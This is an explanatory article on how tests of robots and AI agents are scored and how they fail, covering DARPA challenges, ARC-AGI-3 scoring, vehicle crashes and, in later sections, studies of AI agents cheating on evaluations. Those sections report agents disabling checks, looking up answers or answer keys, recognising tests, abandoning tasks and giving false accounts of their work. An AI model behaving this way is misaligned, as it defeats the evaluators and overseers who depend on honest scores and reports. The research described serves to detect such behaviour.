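DARPA used a pass mark in LAGR, its programme of monthly tests for cross-country robots. To advance to the second phase, a team's software had to drive at least 10 percent faster than DARPA's baseline program on two of the last three tests of the first phase. All eight teams passed.

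Requiring a team to beat the mark on at least two of three tests reduces the effect of one lucky or unlucky day. If the tests are independent and the team has probability *p* of beating the mark on each, it advances with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A team with a 90 percent chance on each test advances 97 percent of the time, and one with a 30 percent chance advances 22 percent of the time.

The mark was absolute. It didn't depend on how the other teams performed, so all of them could advance, or none. Jackel and colleagues, who worked on the programme, explain that DARPA wanted to avoid making the teams compete for second-phase contracts. If DARPA had promised contracts to the best four, every team that improved would have pushed another closer to elimination. With an absolute mark, a team could give a rival its code without reducing its own chance of funding, and Jackel and colleagues report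 that teams were more willing to share methods and code as a result.

This is the organisers' own account, and DARPA ran no parallel programme with a limited number of places for comparison, but the incentive they describe is plausible. Sharing also affects the result. If eight teams exchange code, they may pass partly because of the same good idea, and their eight passes then count for less than eight independent successes.

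The ARC Prize Foundation encourages sharing differently. Its teams compete for a limited number of prizes but must publish their code before they receive official scores on the private tasks. It also pays for good open-source entries partway through the contest. According to ARC Prize, the second- and third-placed teams in the June 2026 round both started from the foundation's template. This arrangement lets an organiser rank entrants and still get them to publish. However, teams may hold back an idea until a deadline, whereas DARPA's teams had less to lose by sharing early.

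Jackel and colleagues called LAGR's first mark "rather modest". They chose it so that teams could try risky approaches that might not be fully developed after 15 months. A demanding mark would have favoured teams that made small, safe improvements to the baseline. But passing revealed little, since a team at 1.2 times the baseline's speed got the same result as one at 2.2 times. DARPA kept that information by also recording the speeds.

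DARPA raised its requirements over the three phases of Learning Locomotion, its programme for four-legged robots. The required speed rose from 1.2 centimetres per second in the first phase to 4.2 in the second and 7.2 in the third, and the obstacles grew from 4.8 to 10.8 centimetres. Such a schedule allows early experiments without committing the evaluator to a low final standard. DARPA also planned to keep only three of the six teams for the third phase, so the teams had less reason to help one another as that choice approached.

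### A continuous score

A continuous score keeps the differences that a threshold or pass mark discards, but the evaluator has to decide beforehand how much each kind of success is worth. ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for completing the levels of a game in few actions. An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning and calculations between moves cost nothing. For a completed level, the rule is

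level score = min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²).

If the human baseline is 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| Agent's actions | (Human / agent)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.23 | 115% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

An agent that takes nine actions already reaches the cap. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, min(1.15, human / agent)², applies the cap before squaring. It would give 123 percent for nine actions and allow as much as 132 percent. But the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both limit a level to 115 percent. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a harness for such games, gives the version used above.

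The designers squared the ratio because they thought 50 percent was too generous for an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person. The last row of the table is mostly theoretical, because the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions. An agent that finishes a level just inside that limit gets 4 percent.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, stopping agents there barely changes their scores, because such slow play would earn little anyway. That is true of the level where the agent is stuck, but if the stop also ends the game, an agent that learns slowly and then plays well could lose most of its score, because the later levels are worth more.

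In a five-level game, the levels count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the game's score. The designers made the first level easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it, so they gave it the least weight. They also cap the game's score at the combined weight of the completed levels. An agent that misses only the last of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7 percent, however efficiently it played the others. In a ten-level game, an agent that misses only the last level can score up to 45/55, or 81.8 percent.

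These weights reflect a judgement about whether it is worse to be slow or to get stuck. In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the public game SC25 but scored only 42.5 percent, because it used 1,285 actions against a human baseline of 350. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.3 percent on another game, SP80, despite completing only five of its six levels. Someone who needs an agent to finish the job might well prefer the lower-scoring result. An evaluator can make this difference visible by reporting the number of completed levels alongside the total score.

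The cap hides differences at the top of the scale. On the game M0R0, three models using Zeng and colleagues' harness took 221, 278 and 242 actions in their best-known configurations, against a human baseline of 1,107, and all scored 100 percent. The designers accepted this because, without a cap, one accidental shortcut could dominate a game's score. If an agent took two actions to complete a level with a human baseline of 20, the squared ratio would be 100. Even on the first of five levels, which has a weight of only 1/15, this would add 667 percent to the game's score.

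The forum critic momom2 objected that the rule is "close to a binary metric" because it punishes anything below human performance and conceals anything above it. The rule does conceal performance above the human level, but the penalty below that level is steep, not binary. An agent 20 percent less efficient than the baseline still gets 64 percent for a level, and models have since recorded many scores between 0 and 100.

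momom2 also accused the designers of arranging the metric so that humans would score well. The foundation included only games that at least two people had completed, so the claim that humans can solve 100 percent of them is partly a result of the selection. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games by people seeing them for the first time. They completed the whole game in 145 of those attempts, or 42 percent. An agent that scores 100 percent has therefore done considerably better than a typical first-time player.

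### The AI Cyber Challenge

In its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA tested software agents on withheld tasks, allowed no human help and fixed the prizes in advance. Seven teams built programs to find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software. The organisers planted new flaws in the code and scored the teams on a continuous scale. In August 2025, DARPA announced the results and awarded $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million to the top three teams.

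A language model could have seen much of the original software during training, but it could not have memorised flaws the organisers had just written. The contest therefore tested whether an agent could find new faults in partly familiar code, which is also what maintainers of popular software would want it to do.

Teams earned more for repairing a flaw than for finding it, and lost part of their score if too many of their submissions were wrong. Without such a penalty, a program could report every suspicious line and leave people to sort through the results. By setting the penalty, the evaluator in effect decides how many false alarms to accept for each real flaw. In a simplified version, a correct report earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, so an agent gains on average from submitting a report only if the report's chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty,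 the agent should submit everything. The threshold is 50 percent with a penalty of one point and 80 percent with a penalty of four.

The seven programs together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. These are combined totals, so a user who ran only one program should expect less. Team Atlanta, led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the $4 million. The ranking depends on how the scoring weighted discoveries, repairs and mistakes, and different weights could have produced a different order.

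### The cost of fixing a rule

An evaluator who promises not to change a scoring rule must keep any faults found later. ARC-AGI-3's original scoring had two faults that became clear only after people had used the benchmark widely. The baseline for each level was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best human player. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was shorter, so a low baseline could reflect a lucky guess. The score for each level was also originally capped at 100 percent, so a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not get full marks for the game, even after beating it easily on every other level.

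ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the correction to 14 April, about three weeks after the contest opened. The baseline became the median number of actions among players who completed the level, and the cap rose to 115 percent. If five people complete a level in 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20 actions, the baseline is now 15 instead of 12, and an agent that takes 20 actions gets 56 percent instead of 36.

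ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point overall, at a time when every leading model scored below 1 percent. The changes also made the grand prize easier to win. A perfect score used to require an agent to match the second-best person on every level. Under the new rule, an agent that reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game can use 19 percent more actions than the median person on the last level and still get a perfect score. ARC Prize's statement that a perfect score means matching the median person on every level is therefore slightly wrong.

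The foundation published the change and its reasons, and the faults were real. But a rule that can change is less of a safeguard, because an evaluator who corrects faults after seeing scores must choose which ones to correct, and that choice may unintentionally favour somebody. In its contests, ARC Prize can also award prizes at its "sole discretion" and give more or fewer of them according to the spirit of the prize. It could use that power to refuse money to an entry that exploited a loophole, or to reward one that the rules had missed.

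Faults matter more when a developer trains an agent to maximise the score. Training strengthens whatever actions led to a high score, whether or not the evaluator intended them to count. Suppose an agent stumbles on a loophole once in 100,000 runs. A developer who tests the agent 500 times has a 0.5 percent chance of seeing it. Over a million training runs, the loophole would come up ten times on average, and each time the training would make the agent a little more likely to use it again. Exploiting a fault too rare to notice in testing can thus become the agent's usual method. Researchers have observed such cheating in trained agents.

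The designers of ARC-AGI-3 used the same brute force to look for some of these faults. They ran random players for up to a million steps to check that luck would not complete any level after the first, and required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Random play can uncover a crash or an accidental win, but it is a poor substitute for an agent that has learned to look for shortcuts. The cap on each level's score limits the damage from any shortcuts that remain, because none can earn more than 15 percent above the human baseline.

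Training will not necessarily exploit a fault in the reward. The developer must be able to reproduce the fault, so a flaw confined to one hidden game is hard to train on. A flaw in the published formula, or in software that the public and hidden games share, is much easier. The agent also needs a way to reach the fault. A vehicle in the Mojave could improve its finishing time only by driving faster, however long its developers had trained it. Even when training could exploit a fault, doing so may take more effort than solving the task properly, particularly for an agent that is already good at it.

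The argument does not show that evaluators should avoid fixed rules, because an agent can also learn to satisfy a judge who decides case by case, and nobody else can check that judge's standard. A practical compromise is to fix the rule for one round, keep every trace, and correct faults before the next. With a scoring rule like ARC-AGI-3's, the evaluator can then recalculate old scores from the recorded action counts and publish both versions. Recalculating corrects errors in how the rule counted actions, but it cannot show what an agent would have done if its developer had trained it for the corrected rule.

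## How do vehicles and robots fail in these tests?

A vehicle's distance or finishing time does not show why it failed. To find the cause, an engineer works back from the outcome to the first thing that went wrong. That fault may be in the vehicle's mechanics, power supply, sensors or estimate of its own position. It may also be in perception, the software that turns sensor readings into a map of road and obstacles, or in planning and control, which choose a path and operate the steering and throttle. Other vehicles or the way the evaluator runs the test can also cause a failure. Many failures have several of these causes, so how an engineer classifies them often depends on how far back the evidence goes.

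### Mechanics and power

After the 2005 desert race, DARPA concluded that every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing and that the contest was "in large measure a software race". But at least two vehicles had mechanical or electrical faults that affected their results.

H1ghlander, which Carnegie Mellon had set to drive faster than its other truck, led the DARPA Grand Challenge for about two hours. It then struggled on climbs and could no longer reach the speeds its computers commanded. The team checked the fuel, oil, transmission and electrical system without finding the cause. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Carnegie Mellon Solves 12-Year-Old DARPA Grand Challenge Mystery*, the likely cause was found while the university was cleaning the truck for an anniversary display. A team member leaned his knee against a small filter between the engine's control module and its fuel injectors,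 and the engine began to die. The engine ran normally from a cold start when nobody touched the filter.

The team estimated that H1ghlander lost over 40 minutes because of the drop in engine power. It finished about 20 minutes behind the winner, Stanley, based on DARPA's average speeds, so it would probably have won with a sound engine. The filter may have deteriorated during its years in storage, so it isn't certain that it caused the problem in the race. But the engine was already running roughly when a person drove the truck away from the finish line in 2005, which is consistent with a fault of this kind.

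In practice less than three weeks before the race, H1ghlander left a narrow track, drove up a slope and rolled over. Several team members suspected that this driving error had damaged the filter and so led to the engine fault in the race.

CajunBot, from the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, stopped for good after 17 miles. It steered by braking the wheels on one side, as Lakhotia, Maida and colleagues explain in *CajunBot*. Electric actuators pulled two brake levers, one for each side, and pulling both stopped the vehicle. When DARPA sent a pause signal, the software applied the brakes while the rest of the machine stayed on. During one long pause, an actuator's motor drew too much current for too long and burned out, so the vehicle could not restart. The motor was probably straining to hold a brake lever in place, and a short pause might never have exposed this weakness.

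### Sensing and position

A vehicle can put an obstacle in the wrong place even if its laser scanner measures the distance correctly. CajunBot had no active suspension, so bumps shook its scanners, which were aimed at the ground about 16 metres ahead. To map each scan, the software needed the vehicle's position and tilt when the scan was taken. If it used a reading from just after a bump, and the tilt had changed by one degree, a point 16 metres away would shift by 16 × tan 1°, or about 28 centimetres, which could make flat ground look like a rock. Lakhotia and colleagues dealt with this by matching measurements by the time they were taken, instead of always using the latest reading from each sensor.

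Alice, the California Institute of Technology's vehicle, completed several qualifying runs in 2005 but stopped at a concrete barrier about 8 miles into the race. The team's paper, *Alice*, attributes the failure to a combination of sensing and control problems.

Another run ended after a mile, possibly because of dust. DARPA's results identify the vehicle as MITRE Meteorites. The dust explanation comes from an online encyclopaedia entry, *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*, and remains unconfirmed without an account from the team.

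### Perception

In 2004, one vehicle went into reverse after encountering some sagebrush, according to a Scientific American summary that DARPA quoted. It was apparently TerraMax, a large truck that, according to DARPA's official results, detected bushes near the road several times, backed up and corrected itself, then could go no further at mile 1.2. A laser scanner can detect a bush as readily as a rock. Software that treats both as solid will stop for plants a truck could drive over, but less cautious software may drive into a rock.

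Princeton PAVE's *2005 Grand Challenge* traces the failure of Princeton University's vehicle to tracking software that did not delete all its references to obstacles the vehicle had already passed. Thousands of these references accumulated until they overwhelmed the computers. The steering became unstable at about 9.6 miles, and the run ended.

The qualifying course was only 2.5 miles long. If obstacles accumulated at a steady rate, the computers would have been tracking about a quarter as many at the end of that course as when they failed in the race, so even a perfect qualifying run might not have revealed the fault. The race was Princeton's longest continuous autonomous drive, so the team had no earlier run of that length in which to discover it.

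Golem 2, from the Golem Group and the University of California, Los Angeles, also failed only after a longer drive. In one qualifying run, it passed all 50 gates and avoided all five obstacles. In the race, it covered 22 miles in just under an hour before a memory-management failure caused it to crash, according to *The Golem Group / UCLA Autonomous Ground Vehicle*. It averaged about 22 miles per hour up to that point, while Stanley averaged 19 over the whole route. The two stretches were not equally difficult, but the comparison shows that Golem 2's 14th place is a poor measure of its driving before the crash.

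### Planning and control

Scientific American wrote that Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, the best vehicle of 2004, took a hairpin turn "a little too fast". DARPA recorded that it veered off course on mountain switchbacks at mile 7.4 and got caught on a berm, a bank of earth. Neither account explains why it was going too fast. The apparent cause is a planning failure, in which the planner chose a bad speed, but the planner might instead have chosen a reasonable speed based on an incorrect estimate of the vehicle's position.

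Digital Auto Drive's pickup got stuck on a football-sized rock at mile 6.0. DARPA recorded only that it had stopped to let a wrecker through and could not continue afterwards. Bruce Hall, a team member, told Scientific American that the pickup had come to a fork and headed for the middle instead of choosing left or right. It then failed to use enough throttle to get over the rock. A planner that averages two good paths can choose a bad one between them, even when the sensors have detected both roads.

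The Golem Group's 2004 vehicle stopped on a steep hill with its engine running because its controller did not apply enough throttle to climb. A person would have pressed the pedal harder. Digital Auto Drive's vehicle also stopped where more throttle might have helped, although its first mistake was its choice of path. These two vehicles were the third- and fourth-best of 2004.

### The MIT and Cornell collision

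Vehicles in the desert races seldom had to deal with one another. In DARPA's Urban Challenge, on 3 November 2007, eleven driverless vehicles shared the streets of a disused air base with cars driven by people. Teams received the road map 24 hours beforehand and their list of checkpoints on the day. They could not practise with the combinations of finalists they would meet during the race.

About four and a half hours in, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Talos collided at low speed with Cornell University's Skynet. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), written by members of both teams, reconstructs the accident from the two vehicles' logs.

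| Stage | Skynet | Talos |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the turn | Enters the junction, brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, and reverses | Passes the DARPA car that was following Skynet |
| At the junction | Moves forward again, then stops because its software finds no clear path | Reaches the stop line, detects no moving vehicle and starts to pass Skynet on the left |
| Just before impact | Finds a clear path and moves forward | Turns right, across Skynet's path, to enter the lane |
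| Last second | Starts tracking Talos as a moving obstacle | Finds its path blocked about half a second before impact and begins an emergency stop |

Skynet's planner drew the lane by joining GPS points with straight lines. On this sharp turn, that left out part of the real lane, and concrete barriers took up much of what remained. Small changes in the laser readings were then enough to make the path appear blocked. Once, the software created a phantom obstacle that lasted about two seconds and triggered the routine that made Skynet reverse.

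Talos's software classed obstacles as static or moving, and reported an object as moving only above 3 metres per second. Skynet was moving at about 1.5 metres per second, so Talos treated it as static and did not predict where it would go. The threshold was set high to limit phantom vehicles. When a vehicle passes a gap, the visible part of a wall behind the gap changes, and the wall can look like an approaching car.

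MIT had previously tried to identify vehicles by size and position. During a DARPA visit in June 2007, that software briefly lost track of a car waiting at a junction, then counted it as a new arrival and let Talos go out of turn. The team switched to the static-or-moving scheme to avoid such errors, but the change introduced the blind spot that contributed to the next failure.

Talos had already hit another slow-moving vehicle, Caroline, about an hour and a half before it collided with Skynet. It had treated Caroline as a static obstacle too. The two collisions suggest a general weakness in the software, although each required an unusual sequence of events.

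Skynet also had poor information about Talos, so nothing prompted it to wait. The lasers on its sides scanned vertically and could not measure a passing vehicle's speed. Its planner ignored Talos at first because Talos was outside the lane Skynet had drawn.

The vehicles had come close together because of a different error, a bug in Talos's map that made its lane 3 metres too wide and let it pass the DARPA car instead of queuing behind it. Fletcher and colleagues concluded that Talos would have passed safely if Skynet had stayed still, and would have yielded if Skynet had moved fast enough to count as a moving vehicle. They list seven contributing factors in the software and attribute all except the map bug to hard trade-offs rather than simple mistakes.

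One of those trade-offs came partly from the qualifying test. The teams had tuned their vehicles to enter the correct lane quickly, which was essential on a qualifying course with heavy oncoming traffic. The road at the collision site was one-way, so Talos had no such reason to cut in close to Skynet. This resembles overfitting, since the behaviour suited a known test but was wrong for conditions in the final.

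Both vehicles had only scrapes and went on to finish. The teams were analysing their own failures, but they had to reconcile their accounts with two independent sets of logs, so their explanation is much better than a spectator's description or a one-line race result.

### Failures caused by the test procedure

Evaluators can create a dangerous situation while trying to prevent one. Earlier in the Urban Challenge, a robot called Ben had come between another robot, Knight Rider, and its DARPA supervision car. Officials paused Knight Rider in the right-hand lane, expecting Ben to pass on the left. But Ben had already checked that the right-hand lane was clear and begun moving into it, so officials had to pause Ben too to prevent a collision.

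In the 2005 race, one vehicle's failure could also change the test for those behind it. A member of the Insight Racing team recalled in the forum thread *DARPA Grand Challenge* that officials held his truck and several others for a long time while they cleared Alice from the course. Another participant, Brian Dean, wrote that DARPA had also cut out an 11-mile section and that its tracking system did not at first account for this. If so, the distances displayed during the race were temporarily wrong. These are unofficial recollections, but they illustrate why an evaluator needs to log its own actions as well as the vehicles'.

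CajunBot's burned-out motor also belongs partly in this category. The team built an actuator that could not survive the pause, but DARPA set the length of the pause. Whether the failure should count against the vehicle depends on the target distribution. A military truck may well have to wait for hours with its brakes on. If long waits are not part of the intended work, the evaluator has added a requirement by accident.

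### Learned robots and drivers

Many newer robots use a learned *policy*, usually a neural network, to turn camera images and other inputs into actions. DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, developed software with learned components for driving off-road without GPS or a map of the route. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), soldiers used RACER vehicles in a mine-clearing demonstration in October 2025 and for long-range reconnaissance in an exercise the following month.

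The software predicts ground that its sensors cannot yet detect, such as the road beyond the crest of a hill, and slows the vehicle when its predictions are uncertain. This could avoid the kind of needless stops that TerraMax made. It could also cause a new kind of failure, in which the software predicts a road with high confidence where there is none. DARPA says the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention but gives no success rates, distances between interventions or list of failures, so the trials are evidence that the system can work but not of how often it does.

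Stuart Young, who managed the programme, said that retraining a model for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. That speed would be useful to an army, but it could also let a team retrain on the test site the day before a trial. An evaluator should therefore freeze the model before revealing the site.

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities and institutes chose their own tasks and scenes for robot arms, then ran two policies without knowing which was which. They compared seven policies in more than 600 paired trials. Letting each evaluator choose the scene makes it hard for a developer to tune a policy to one laboratory's table and lighting. But the main result is a ranking, so even the best policy could fail many of its tasks.

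The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge gave entrants an absolute score for controlling a simulated two-armed robot in 50 long household tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. *Task Adaptation of Vision-Language-Action Model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) reports that the winning policy scored 26 percent on both the public and the private leaderboard. The equal scores are a good sign that the policy had not overfitted to the public cases, but developers knew the 50 tasks and had human demonstrations of them. The winners also added correction rules specific to the challenge, which might not help a robot with other chores.

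The CARLA Leaderboard tests submitted driving software on secret routes in a simulated city. CarLLaVA, the 2024 winner among entries that used no detailed map, scored 6.87 out of 100 (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Its successor, SimLingo, scored about 85 on another CARLA test, Bench2Drive, and completed about two thirds of the routes without a violation (Renz and colleagues, 2025). Bench2Drive's 220 routes are public, but they are also much shorter than the Leaderboard's and usually contain one hazard each, so the difference in scores does not measure the effect of secrecy.

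The low score on long routes comes partly from how the leaderboard combines failures. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, which is 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but does each of these twice scores 0.6² × 0.7², or about 18 percent. A car that stops a quarter of the way along without a violation scores higher, at 25 percent.

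### When a failure does not lower the score

Most failures of physical vehicles lower the score. A vehicle may get stuck on a berm, hit a barrier or slow down, and the damage and logs help engineers find out why. The evaluator may misidentify the cause but will seldom mistake the failure for a successful run.

When penalties are multiplied, a vehicle can sometimes score higher by stopping early. Suppose a simulated car averages ten collisions with other vehicles over a full route, occurring at random, and each multiplies its score by 0.6. If it drives a fraction *x* of the route, its expected score is *x* · e^(−4*x*). Driving the full route scores 1.8 percent on average, while stopping after a quarter scores 9.2 percent. A developer could therefore get the highest expected score by making this car stop early, even though it would not reach its destination.

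A learned controller may also score well because of an error in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from the 1990s in which Robert Feldt used simulated evolution, which repeatedly varies and selects programs, to design a controller for braking aircraft as they landed. Some programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded the force as zero. Because the scoring rule rewarded low strain on the aircraft, these programs received perfect scores for landings that would have destroyed it.

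A flaw in what the evaluator can observe has the same effect. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people watched short videos of a simulated robot and chose the better attempt at grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were holding the object. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In both cases the run looked like a success and there was no wreck to prompt an investigation, though on a real runway Feldt's controller would have failed at the first landing.

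## How do learned software agents fail in these tests?

Like vehicles, software agents can lose track of where they are, repeat themselves or stop early, which lowers their score. But an agent that can search the web and run commands can also raise its score without doing the task, like the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object. An evaluator who looks only at the results will record this as a success.

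### Failures that lower the score

An agent can lose its plan on a long task if the harness discards earlier parts of the record. This happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where its score nearly tripled once OpenAI stopped the harness from discarding them.

An agent that loses track of what it has tried may repeat it. Sol may have done this in the game SC25, where it took more than three times as many actions as the human baseline. But some of the extra actions may have been useful exploration, and an evaluator would have to read the trace to tell exploration from repetition.

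Other agents give up. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) describes a batch of 23 cybersecurity tasks in which xAI's Grok 4.20 ended 18 within six messages and used no tools in 13. The same model did work on these tasks when its instructions were worded differently, so it was able to attempt them.

An agent's account of its own work can also be false. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, agreed every time to follow a set procedure and never followed it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saw similar behavior on its Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that an agent might, for instance, use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The best agents now do passable work on about a fifth of these projects,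 up from 2.5 percent a year earlier.

Poor transfer to unfamiliar tasks is harder to notice because the agent may be improving on familiar ones. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, for example, Sol fixed some of its failures, but its score on held-out shopping tasks fell by about 7 points.

Agents can produce a correct result and still fail on safety. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports on 53,100 runs of ShellBench, a test of 100 everyday office tasks, by 12 models in five harnesses. Agents met the correctness requirements in 26,151 runs, or 49 percent. Among those runs, the evaluators counted 2,589 safety failures, about one for every ten runs, which a score based only on correctness would have missed.

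### Passing without doing the task

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its earlier agent tests for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, sorts the cases it found into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information during the test that gives away the answer. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing what the task was meant to require.

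Both kinds of failure occurred on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real software faults that programmers have since repaired. OpenAI's o3 passed two of 498 tasks by looking up newer versions of the software, which contained the repair. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by satisfying the tests without properly repairing the fault. In one case it disabled the check that reported the problem. The highest rate was on CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a particular security flaw. In 4.8 percent of the logs, agents produced the required effect on the target without using that flaw.

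These agents did not necessarily break an explicit rule. CAISI's *Background* argues that this doesn't affect whether a score is valid, which depends on what the evaluator meant to measure. If the test is meant to measure repair, copying someone else's repair spoils the measurement even if nobody forbade it. Explicit rules do matter to someone deciding whether to trust an agent, because ignoring a stated rule is worse than using a shortcut nobody mentioned. Cheating rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the reader knows what the agents were told.

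The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter definition, counting an action as cheating if it is outside the task's stated scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its monitoring program may have missed some attempts.

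When asked, the agents did not reliably report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

### Recognising the test

An agent that can tell which test it is taking may be able to look for that test's answers. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while taking this test, worked through a list of known tests, identified BrowseComp and obtained its protected answer key. PKM Wiki's unofficial summary, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, reports that this happened in two runs and that most of the leaked answers came from public sources, such as papers and blog posts.

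The effect on the score was small. Anthropic found 11 questions that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had answered in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right, which lowered the score from 86.81 percent to 86.57 percent. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9 percent and understated the agents' ability, since they could evidently answer most of those questions without the leaks.

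An agent that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in ordinary use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation itself while being tested. METR (2026) warns that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying than Sol, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating could therefore mean either that a model rarely cheats or that it hides its cheating.

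### The Dreadnode study

Kouremetis and colleagues at the AI security company Dreadnode measured how much cheating inflates scores and how well instructions prevent it. In July 2026, they published results for 22 models from seven companies on 23 tasks from Cybench, a public collection of *capture-the-flag* puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent has to break into a practice system, or work out how it operates, to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The tasks came from past competitions, whose entrants often publish their solutions.

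Every model used the same harness, which included web search tools, and had up to 30 minutes per task. Each attempted all 23 tasks under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The second, called standard, told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test's files. The third, called severe, listed the forbidden actions, warned that the test was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

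This produced 22 × 23 × 3 = 1,518 traces. A language model read each one for signs of cheating, and a program then searched the traces for suspicious actions the model had missed. The model reviewed the cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided any that remained unresolved. The researchers excluded the 23 traces in which Grok 4.20 had barely attempted the tasks and analysed the remaining 1,495.

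| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| All passes | 210 (41.5%) | 204 (42.2%) | 185 (36.6%) |
| Passes without cheating | 132 (26.1%) | 174 (36.0%) | 174 (34.4%) |
| Passes with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |

Without any instruction, 78 of the 210 passes, or 37.1 percent, involved cheating. Twenty-one of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, failed every task under that condition, so its lack of cheating is little evidence in its favor. Agents also often failed without cheating, in 207 of the 506 runs.

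The agents tried to cheat in 167 runs and passed only 78 of them. In 161 of the 167, they searched the web for the solution.

Passes that involved cheating account for the difference between 41.5 and 26.1 percent. The agents may have been able to solve more than 26.1 percent of the tasks without cheating, because an agent that finds an answer online never shows whether it could have managed without it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without any instruction, 11 of them with cheating. Under the standard instruction, it passed 20 and cheated on none, so its eight clean passes in the first condition greatly understated its ability. Across all the agents, clean passes rose from 132 to 174 under the severe instruction, even though total passes fell.

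Stronger wording does not always help, however. Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks legitimately under the standard instruction but 14 under the severe one. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can shift a model's result by about four tasks in either direction. The drop of six is larger than that, so the warning may have discouraged this agent from taking some legitimate steps. But with so many models, each attempting every task only once per condition, a few large changes are likely to occur by chance.

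The instructions also changed how agents cheated. Runs in which agents cheated using the web fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which they looked for answers in the test's own machinery rose from 15 to 20. That increase is small enough to be chance, but seven models that had not searched the machinery without an instruction did so under the severe one. An evaluator who checked only web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

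### Why NIST found so little cheating on Cybench

CAISI had found successful cheating in 0.3 percent of its Cybench logs. Part of the difference arises because CAISI counted runs that succeeded through cheating as a share of all runs, while Dreadnode's 33.0 percent also includes failed attempts and its 37.1 percent is a share of passes. On CAISI's basis, Dreadnode's figure would be 78 of 506 runs, or 15.4 percent, still about fifty times as high.

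Dreadnode and CAISI also used different standards of proof. Dreadnode labelled a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the solution to that puzzle, even if the search didn't supply it. An agent that searched, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle properly would still be among the 78. CAISI had people confirm each successful case and called its figure a lower bound, because its search tool could have missed some.

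CAISI also tested older models. It found GPT-5 passing with an answer from the web three times and o3 once, and found no cases among models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. CAISI and Dreadnode both tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, and neither found it passing this way. Newer models may be better at finding answers. CAISI's agents also had to reach the web through general programming tools, while Dreadnode's had dedicated search tools.

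Kouremetis and colleagues add that other evaluators may already have told their agents not to cheat, which would lower the rates. Another audit, published in April 2026, falls between the two studies, with cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4 percent). Nobody has rerun the old models under Dreadnode's conditions, so we don't know how much each cause contributes.

CAISI reported that various kinds of unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, and it did not conclude that agents seldom try. In one of its comparisons, all 14 models had tried to guess a flag on at least one puzzle, though no guess succeeded.

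### Shortcuts left within reach

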